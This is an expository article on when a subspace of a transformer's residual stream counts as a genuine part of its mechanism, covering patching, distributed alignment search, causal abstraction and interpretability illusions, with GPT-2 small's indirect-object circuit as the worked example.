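# When a subspace of the residual stream counts as a real part of a transformer's mechanism

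## Subspaces of the residual stream and what is claimed for them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and changes those vectors over a series of layers to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained network carries out by studying its weights and internal activations. They often report that a model stores information, such as which of two names came first in a sentence, in a low-dimensional subspace of these vectors. Such a report can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

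### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector at a position. Each computes something from it and adds the result, and the running total is the residual stream. The usual description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: at any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. For GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, the vector at position i on entry to a layer is exactly

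xᵢ = token embedding + position embedding + the outputs at position i of all earlier attention heads and MLP layers.

The vector has 768 entries, and the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

"Reading" and "writing" are the field's words for two matrix multiplications. A component reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by an output matrix and adding the product back. Training fixes these matrices, so they are the same for every prompt. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each read, complicates the picture slightly. Elhage and colleagues fold all of it into the neighbouring weights except one scale factor per vector.)

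An attention head has four such matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, settle where the head attends: the score of an earlier position j, as seen from position i, is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, settle what the head moves. At position i it adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream. Only the two products affect behaviour, the QK product W_Qᵀ W_K and the OV product W_O W_V. In GPT-2 small each is a 768 × 768 matrix, but each passes through the head's 64-dimensional internal space, so its rank is at most 64. A head can therefore write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, whatever the input, and its value matrix sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero. A single MLP neuron is narrower still, with one direction to which it responds and one along which it writes.

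The limits on what a single head can read do not apply to the model as a whole. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that, for every direction in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the query matrix of at least one later head reads it. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the model" reads a subspace without specifying which component.

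The main reason to study subspaces rather than single coordinates is that the coordinates of the stream have no special standing. Suppose we apply any rotation R to the 768-dimensional space, replacing every output matrix W with RW and every input matrix W with WRᵀ, and rotating the embeddings too. Since RᵀR is the identity, each component receives exactly the input it had before, and the predictions do not change. But coordinate 417 of the original model is now a mixture of many coordinates. Researchers describe this by saying that the residual stream lacks a privileged basis.

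The residual stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. Components can still avoid interfering with one another if they use different subspaces, and whatever a component writes into a subspace stays there until another component cancels it. This makes it plausible that models keep information in subspaces, but it is not evidence for any particular subspace.

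### Projecting, swapping and removing

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. If the columns of a matrix V are k perpendicular unit vectors that form a basis for the subspace, the orthogonal projector onto it is VVᵀ. For any activation x, VVᵀx is the part of x inside the subspace, and x − VVᵀx is the remainder, which is perpendicular to the subspace. Any other basis of perpendicular unit vectors for the same subspace has the form VQ, where Q is a k × k orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection), and VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. The projector therefore depends only on the subspace, so an experiment that uses only the projector cannot distinguish one set of axes inside the subspace from another.

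For example, in two dimensions, let the subspace be the span of v = (0.6, 0.8) and let x = (1, 3). Then vᵀx = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, so the component of x along v is 3v = (1.8, 2.4) and the remainder is x − 3v = (−0.8, 0.6).

Subspace patching, or an interchange intervention, runs the model on one input but replaces the activation's component in the subspace with the component from another input. If x is the activation on the first input and a is the activation on the second, the patched activation is (I − VVᵀ)x + VVᵀa. For a single direction v, this reduces to x + (vᵀa − vᵀx)v. Ablation removes the component, and its variants differ in what they replace it with. The table shows the result of applying each operation to x = (1, 3), with a = (10, 0), so vᵀa = 6, and with a mean activation μ for which vᵀμ = 5.

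| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching from a | x − VVᵀx + VVᵀa | (2.8, 5.4) |
| Zero ablation | x − VVᵀx | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Mean ablation | x − VVᵀx + VVᵀμ | (2.2, 4.6) |
| Resample ablation, with a drawn at random | x − VVᵀx + VVᵀa | (2.8, 5.4) |

Patching and resample ablation use the same arithmetic for different purposes. In patching, the experimenter picks the second input because it has a known value of the variable under study, then checks whether the output changes to match that value. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns V by gradient descent so that this check succeeds as often as possible. In resample ablation, the experimenter picks the second input at random to destroy the information. The vector (2.8, 5.4) is neither x nor a, and a patched activation may be one that no real prompt produces.

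The choice of replacement value affects the results of an ablation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed whole attention heads from GPT-2 small and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They attribute this to zero being an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only what varies across the reference inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. The same reasoning applies to ablating a subspace.

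One more tool connects subspaces to weights. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one parts,

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

each with an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a strength sₖ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Suppose M has the single part s = 2, v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (0, 1). Applied to (1, 3) it measures vᵀx = 3, doubles it, and returns (0, 6). Applied to (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to v, it returns zero. The inputs that a matrix sends to zero form its null space, and the orthogonal complement, here the line along v, is its row space. The OV product of a GPT-2 small head has at most 64 parts of this kind, so the decomposition gives an ordered list of candidate subspaces before anyone runs the model.

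### How close two subspaces are

Two methods rarely return the same subspace, so we need to measure how close their results are. For two directions, the cosine of the angle between them is enough. For larger subspaces with orthonormal bases V₁ and V₂, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to those already found in their own subspace. If all the cosines are 1, the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, and the two coincide when their dimensions are equal. If all are 0, the subspaces are orthogonal. For example, in three dimensions, the horizontal plane has basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a tilted plane might have basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6.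 The first angle is 0° because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt between them, about 53°.

A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d, so a typical cosine in GPT-2 small is about 1/√768, or 0.036. A random direction has an expected share m/d of its squared length inside a fixed m-dimensional subspace, and the average squared cosine between a random k-dimensional subspace and an m-dimensional one (with k no larger than m) is also m/d. This baseline rises quickly with the subspace's dimension. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a random unit vector has about half its length in a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. For matrices whose directions have unequal strengths, Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that a strength-weighted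 version of the squared overlap also averages exactly 1/d under random rotation.

These baselines assume that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true in trained models. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in wide models concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Two subspaces fitted to data may both fall in such a region and overlap well above 1/d for reasons unrelated to the task. An overlap above chance is therefore weak evidence unless the comparison includes subspaces that capture a similar amount of ordinary variation.

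### Indirect object identification as a running example

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 in logits (the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities), or odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task. The two numbers need not conflict, since the 99.3% requires only that the correct name score higher than the repeated one, not higher than every other word.

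The same authors traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its core works as follows, where 7.9 means head 9 of layer 7, with both numbered from zero.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal about that token's position. Two induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John", write the same kind of signal. At the last position of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy the signal across. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then read it through their query matrices. This lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to into the output.

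The circuit keeps 87% of the logit gap when every other head is replaced by its average, but it is not a complete account. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some where the two differed by 3.09 logits, nearly the size of the original gap.

What do the S-inhibition heads pass on? It could be the name to avoid ("John"), the place to avoid (the second name in the sentence), or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both carried different information. The resulting average logit gaps, positive where the model still favours "Mary", were these:

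| Information about the name | Position intact | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", but inverting the name signal alone does not. The gap in all six cells is approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 if intact, −1 if inverted and 0 if random. The average error of this fit is 7% of the original gap. Adding text before the names barely changed the gap (from 3.56 to 3.57), which suggests that the position signal encodes relative rather than absolute position.

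This position signal is a good test case for claims about subspaces because it has only two values in these sentences, so a single direction could hold it. The circuit implies that the signal should be in the residual stream at the last position after layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads have written and before the name movers read. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction there. They took a second from the gradient of the name movers' attention, which is the direction along which a small change most strongly shifts attention between the two names. The cosine between the two directions is 0.78, far above the 0.036 expected by chance. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) identified the same heads from the weights and found that the inhibition signal passes from the earlier heads to the later ones through a communication channel of one or two dimensions.

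### Three claims that are easy to run together

At its weakest, the claim that GPT-2 small "represents" the position of the repeated name along a direction v means that an observer can tell the position from an activation's component along v. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) illustrates with a robot-control model that receives instructions such as "pick up the red mug". A probe trained to report the height of the target object may instead have learned the height of the red mug. To find out, one has to change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and check whether the probe now reports the bowl's height. The paper treats a readout that passes such a test as stronger evidence than one that works only on data like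 its training data, but neither shows that the model uses the signal.

A different claim is that v is a handle, meaning that changing the component along v changes behaviour in the desired way. A direction can carry information without being a handle, because, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out, a variable can be linearly readable from a model's activations and still have no causal connection to its outputs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case for function vectors, which induce a task when added to the residual stream. Many of them work even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation, cannot recover the task's answer from the stream. That result concerns one family of decoders, and a probe trained for the purpose might recover more, but it still shows that steering and reading need separate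 tests.

The strongest claim is that v is a variable the model itself computes with. A direction can be a handle on the output without being such a variable. Suppose we take the vector that points from the output weights of "John" to those of "Mary" and add a large multiple of it to the last layer's stream. This would raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John" in any sentence, even one in which nobody gives anything, but GPT-2 small need not use that vector to represent who receives the drink. Makelov and colleagues showed that the same problem can arise in less obvious cases, where swapping the activation along a direction changes the output just as a hypothesis predicts, but does so through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

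Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system, makes the strongest claim more exact. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) writes the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The description is faithful if an intervention on a variable and the corresponding intervention on the network give matching results. Earlier versions of the theory required variables to occupy separate sets of neurons. Subspaces can share neurons, so Geiger and colleagues first translate the activations into new coordinates, such as rotated ones, and intervene there. Their theory allows degrees of faithfulness, and a common measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the algorithm's prediction.

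The strongest claim about the position signal has three parts. On ordinary sentences, earlier heads set the component along v according to where the repeated name appeared. The name movers' attention depends on that component. Swapping one of its ordinary values for the other changes their attention, and therefore the answer, as the algorithm predicts. A subspace is a mechanistic object if it plays this kind of role in the computation, but not if it only carries information or only gives researchers a way to change the model's output.

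### Five criteria

No single experiment settles whether a subspace is a mechanistic object. Five criteria bear on it.

1. Causal sufficiency and necessity: swapping the subspace's component should change the behaviour as the hypothesis predicts, and removing the component should abolish the behaviour. A failed swap suggests that the subspace misses part of the variable or that nothing downstream uses it, while a harmless removal suggests that the model has another copy or a backup route.

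2. Minimal dimension: no smaller subspace should do the same work. If one does, the larger subspace probably includes idle directions, or directions that belong to some other variable.

3. Stability across inputs and prompts: new names, new templates and repeated fits should lead to the same subspace, and it should keep its effect on all of them. A subspace that changes with the data may reflect the quirks of one set of prompts more than anything general in the model.

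4. Agreement between weights and activations: a subspace found from activations should lie within the directions that the relevant earlier components can write and the relevant later ones read. Disagreement may mean that the swap works by some unintended path, but it can also mean that the weights permit a channel which these particular inputs leave unused.

5. Uniqueness under rotation: where a claim names individual axes inside a subspace, some evidence should favour those axes over rotated ones, and no rival subspace should pass the same tests equally well. Without that, the evidence supports at most the subspace as a whole, or a family of subspaces of which the published one is an arbitrary member.

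## Sufficiency tested by swapping a subspace's value

A subspace is causally sufficient for a variable if patching it from a source input changes the model's output exactly as changing that variable alone would. For example, the base could be "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the second of the two names is repeated, and the source "Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a book to", where the first is repeated. If a direction holds the position of the repeated name, patching it from the source into the base should make GPT-2 small answer "John", as though "Mary" were the repeated name. Without patching, the base leads to "Mary" and the source to "Tom", so a swap that only copied the source's answer would produce "Tom" and fail the test.

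### Swapping a value and isolating a subspace

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
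h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm for the task has one variable for x₁ and another for x₂.

The neuron h₁ does not hold x₁, because patching it can give a different output from the one the algorithm predicts. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Changing x₁ in the base to its source value gives (1, 1), so the algorithm predicts "true". Patching h₁ sets it to 0.60, its value on the source, and leaves h₂ at 0.94, its value on the base. They add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". In contrast, the component of the hidden layer along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x₁, and patching it gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs of base and source.

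Some researchers use "sufficient" for a different test, in which they keep only the subspace and ablate everything else. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way for subspaces of Llama-3.1 70B. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) likewise requires that the active concepts alone produce the output, though it concerns concept vectors, not the residual stream.

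A subspace can pass either of the two tests and fail the other. If we keep the component along v in the small network and set the rest to zero, the input (1, 1) gives a hidden layer of (0.94, 0.34). The sum, 1.28, is too small for the network to output "true". The subspace fails the isolation test because the output also depends on x₂.

The whole hidden layer passes the isolation test trivially, because isolating it removes nothing, but it fails the swap test. With base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), patching the whole layer gives "true", whereas swapping only x₁ in the algorithm gives "false". The isolation test therefore checks whether a subspace holds everything the output needs, while the swap test checks whether it holds one particular variable and no other.

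Adding noise to a subspace is a different test from swapping its value. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) estimates a 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and adds noise of equal length inside and outside it. The model tolerates a good deal of noise outside the subspace but degrades rapidly when the noise is inside. This shows that the model is sensitive to the subspace, but it doesn't show what the subspace's values mean, because noise is not a value of any variable. Noise of the same length also has about 55 times the variance per direction when it is spread over 73 directions instead of 4,023. Adding noise to a random 73-dimensional subspace would make a fairer comparison.

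### How distributed alignment search works

We could find v in the small network because we knew the rotation. No one knows the rotation in a trained model, so distributed alignment search learns it in five steps.

1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, with a rule for computing each variable. For indirect object identification it can have a single inner variable Z, which records whether the repeated name came first or second, and a rule that outputs the other name.
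2. Choose where to look: a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. (A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns k as well.)
3. Draw pairs of a base b and a source s. For each pair, run the algorithm on b with Z set to the value it has on s, and record the output as the label.
4. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the base's activation with those of the source, multiply by Rᵀ to undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run. If the first k rows of R form the columns of V, this is the same as patching the subspace with projector VVᵀ.
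5. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the output of the patched network:

L(R) = −Σ log p(A(b; Z ← Z(s)) | b; V ← s)

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s). A(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the algorithm's output after the change to Z, and p is the probability that the patched network gives to that output. With N(b; V ← s) as the patched network's top answer, the interchange intervention accuracy over n pairs is:

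IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; V ← s) = A(b; Z ← Z(s))]

The bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, and can have its own source.

An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the small network, the neuron h₁ scores 15 out of 16 (94%), failing only on the pair worked through above, even though it does not hold x₁. Leaving the base unchanged scores 12 out of 16 (75%), because most swaps of x₁ should not change the output. When the answer is two-way, experimenters can lower this baseline to 50% by choosing pairs so that half the swaps should change the answer.

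### Two perfect scores

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, each a random vector, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers until it solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it implemented each of three algorithms that solve the task. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, where chance is about 0.50.

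| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In layer 1, two orthogonal subspaces behave exactly like the two equalities. Individual neurons did not give a comparable result. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the nearest unrotated version of the learned solution reached 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs. They come from the data used to fit the rotation, but that matters little here because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and the fit used 640,000 examples.

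The same paper reports a perfect IIA of 1.00 in layer 9 of BERT, an early transformer, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, and the hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second (as "dog" implies "mammal") and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Each variable was given 256 of the 768 dimensions. This score also comes from the fitting data, which matters more here because the fit used about 24,000 examples to choose subspaces with well over 100,000 free parameters.

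Geiger and colleagues then searched the subspaces they had found for the identities of individual inputs. They could not find the identity of the first object in the subspace for "the left pair matches" (IIA 0.51), but they could find the identity of a single word almost perfectly in the subspace for word implication (IIA 0.98). They concluded that the word-implication subspace stores the two words side by side and does not encode the relation between them. They could not have detected this from its perfect IIA, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

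### Why the alignment map needs limits

An alignment map translates activations into new coordinates before a swap. In DAS it is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any such function is allowed, some alignment map yields perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. Without further limits on the map, a perfect score therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses.

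The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Every output must be reachable from some activation at every layer, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers give different inputs different activations at every layer with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

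The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many possible activations, we can choose new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the rest identify the base input. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can map it back to any unused activation, and we choose one that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network never has to compute the algorithm's variable, because the map already contains a suitable activation for every pair of source and base inputs.

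*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patching and DAS can produce activations unlike those from real inputs, and adapts a training loss that keeps them closer to real ones. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not rule out the lookup table. Any ordinary activation that clearly leads to "Mary" is surrounded by a small region where every point also leads to "Mary", and the table can use points from that region.

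A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints. The hypothesised algorithm for indirect object identification had one variable, whether the names followed the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four model sizes tested (31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), only the two largest learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint from the start. Results varied somewhat across repeated training runs, and in one of five the search found no good map. The theorem does not cover models that cannot do the task, so these results are a separate warning,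 based only on experiments.

Testing on new data catches some of these false successes. The main experiment used new sentences, but their names had appeared in the fitting data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names absent from that data, the non-linear map failed on the random model and still succeeded on the trained one. Held-out data helped less in the hierarchical equality task, where non-linear maps still exceeded 80% on random networks even though every test input consists of fresh random vectors.

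Sutter and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless we assume something about how the network encodes information. Researchers with good reason to expect a linear encoding can restrict the map to linear functions. Others must trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

### Whether linear subspaces solve the problem

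The claims here all concern linear subspaces, so the dilemma may not apply to them. Some evidence supports this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

A more direct test used two algorithms that compute the same function with different intermediate variables: "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)", where p, q and r each represent whether a pair of vectors match. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one algorithm or the other. At the layer that held the trained variables, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the correct algorithm and about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores. This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish algorithms, but the encoding was linear by design because the training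 had assigned each variable to fixed neurons. We do not know whether the encoding in an ordinary model is linear.

Geiger and colleagues applied linear DAS to random networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. It failed in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure. The rise in IIA also shows that even a linear search can find something to exploit in a wide enough layer. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Their maps for Pythia also assigned half of the stream's dimensions to a single two-valued variable, whereas Makelov and colleagues used one direction for position in GPT-2 small.

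Controls can measure this effect. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) restricts DAS to linear subspaces, measures how well random subspaces and other uninformative swaps do, and reports only the margin above them. Fitting the same number of dimensions in an untrained copy of the model and testing on unfamiliar names would both be useful additions.

The architecture gives a further reason to favour linear maps. Attention heads and MLP layers read the residual stream through matrices, so whatever a component uses must be present in some linear projection of the stream. That projection may still be large, and the information in it may be encoded in a complicated way, because an MLP layer can compute non-linear functions of what it reads. A linear subspace can also have more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week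 in a circle, which lies in a plane, and patching that plane replaces one day with another.

Restricting DAS to linear subspaces therefore allows a hypothesis to fail, which it cannot do under an unrestricted search. But a success may still not be genuine, because Makelov and colleagues showed that even a linear swap can work through a dormant direction.

### What to call a sufficient subspace

Even when a small linear subspace passes the swap test with good controls, the swaps may not show which variable it holds. For example, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies DAS to three instruction-tuned language models that judge whether arithmetic statements are correct. It finds a subspace in these models that appears to encode "arithmetic truth", because patching it can turn wrong answers into right ones.

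On held-out examples, however, a probe trained to read the true answer from the subspace performs at chance, while one trained to read the model's own answer is perfectly accurate. The paper concludes that the subspace encodes the model's bias towards one answer rather than the truth. Reasoning step by step before answering improves the models' accuracy by bypassing this subspace.

A subspace that holds only the model's answer could pass a swap test for truth. Whenever the model judges the source correctly, its answer matches the truth, so patching either has the same effect. The two can be distinguished only with sources that the model gets wrong, where a truth subspace should carry over the correct answer and an answer subspace should carry over the mistake. An overall IIA can hide this difference. If a model were right about 95% of the sources, a subspace that held only its answers could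 still score 95%.

The probe results also limit what the study shows about the models. If a probe reads a model's answer perfectly, its reading matches the truth as often as the model's answer does. A truth probe at chance therefore suggests that the models were right only about half the time on these examples, or that the examples were chosen to produce that accuracy. The result is strong evidence against calling this subspace "truth", but it is not evidence that the models represent truth nowhere else. They may still represent it elsewhere, which would be consistent with their improvement with step-by-step reasoning.

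The position signal in GPT-2 small raises the same difficulty. It could encode the position of the repeated name or the position of the correct answer. With two names, these positions are always opposite, so any swap that changes one changes the other, and both hypotheses get the same IIA. The circuit is evidence for the first, since the S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and reduce the name movers' attention to it. Sentences with three names would allow a direct test, because the position of the repeated name would still leave two possible positions for the answer.

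## When a swap works through a pathway the model does not use

A swap can give the predicted answer on new names and new templates and still work through a pathway the model does not use on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that plays almost no part in indirect object identification, and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, they argue that such cases are simply facts about how networks represent information. The two groups obtained nearly the same measurements, so they disagree mostly about what a successful patch proves.

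### How two ineffective directions make an effective one

Let x be the activation on the base input and a the activation on the source input. Take two perpendicular unit directions, n and r. The direction n is disconnected, meaning that x and a differ along it but no later component responds to it. The direction r is dormant, meaning that later components would respond to a change along it but x and a have the same value there.

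Patching along n alone does nothing, because later components do not respond to the change. Patching along r alone does nothing either, because there is no difference to copy. But suppose we patch along a mixture of the two, v = n cos θ + r sin θ. If δ is the difference between the two activations along n, then vᵀ(a − x) = δ cos θ, and the patch adds

δ cos θ · v = (δ cos² θ) n + (δ cos θ sin θ) r

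to the base activation. The n term has no effect downstream, but the r term does. The difference along n has set the size of a push along r, where the two inputs never differed. Since cos θ sin θ = ½ sin 2θ, the push is largest at 45°, an equal mixture, where it is half of δ.

Both ingredients are easy to find inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps the layer's 3,072 neurons to the stream's 768 dimensions, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. If the stream carries the position of the repeated name, the neurons that read the stream will vary with it, and part of that variation will fall in the null space, which supplies n. The output matrix also has full rank, so for any direction that later heads read, some pattern of neuron activity writes along it, which supplies r. Neither ingredient requires the layer to do anything for the task. Makelov and colleagues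 therefore expect to find an illusory direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the stream.

### A network with three hidden units

They illustrate the problem with a linear network that copies a number t from input to output. Its input weights are (1, 0, 1) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden layer is (t, 0, t) and the output is 0·t + 2·0 + 1·t = t. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

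Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Now take v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. The two hidden layers differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping along v gives the correct output for every pair of inputs, so v would score a perfect IIA, even though the third unit still holds the base value and the second unit is zero for every real input.

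The direction v is not obviously the wrong answer here. If we rotate the first two coordinates by 45°, so that v becomes an axis, the three hidden values contribute t, −t and t to the output. Then v is as good a copy of the input as the third unit, and the other rotated axis happens to cancel v's contribution. Wu and colleagues take this as an example of a network with more than one correct high-level description. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in such a small network. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the rest of the stream, which would describe the model poorly because its heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs.

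### The measurements in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions for the position of the repeated name, both at the last token. One was in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, and the other was in the residual stream after layer 8. Each base sentence and its source contained the same two names in opposite orders. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that were absent from the fitting data.

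They measured the fall in the logit gap between the correct name and the repeated one, as a percentage of the original gap. A value of 0% means the swap did nothing, 100% means the model no longer favours either name on average, and a negative value means the swap made the model more confident in the right answer. A complete swap of the position signal need not reach 200%, which would fully reverse the gap, because the heads also pass on the name to avoid, and that name is the same in both sentences. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position signal, the gap fell by 128%.

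In the table, "flipped" is the share of swaps after which the model predicted the repeated name. The row-space and null-space parts are explained below.

| What is swapped | MLP: fall in gap | MLP: flipped | Stream: fall in gap | Stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
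| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The last two rows show the results of the row-space test. This test splits a learned direction into two parts, one in the null space and one in the row space of the matrix that reads the activation, and patches along each part separately. If the direction works because later components read a signal that varies between the inputs, removing the null-space part should barely reduce the patch's effect. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect.

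Other measurements fit the derivation above. The null-space and row-space parts of the MLP direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest push. The null-space part separates the two kinds of sentence much more clearly than the row-space part does. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which copies everything the layer computed about position, does not help.

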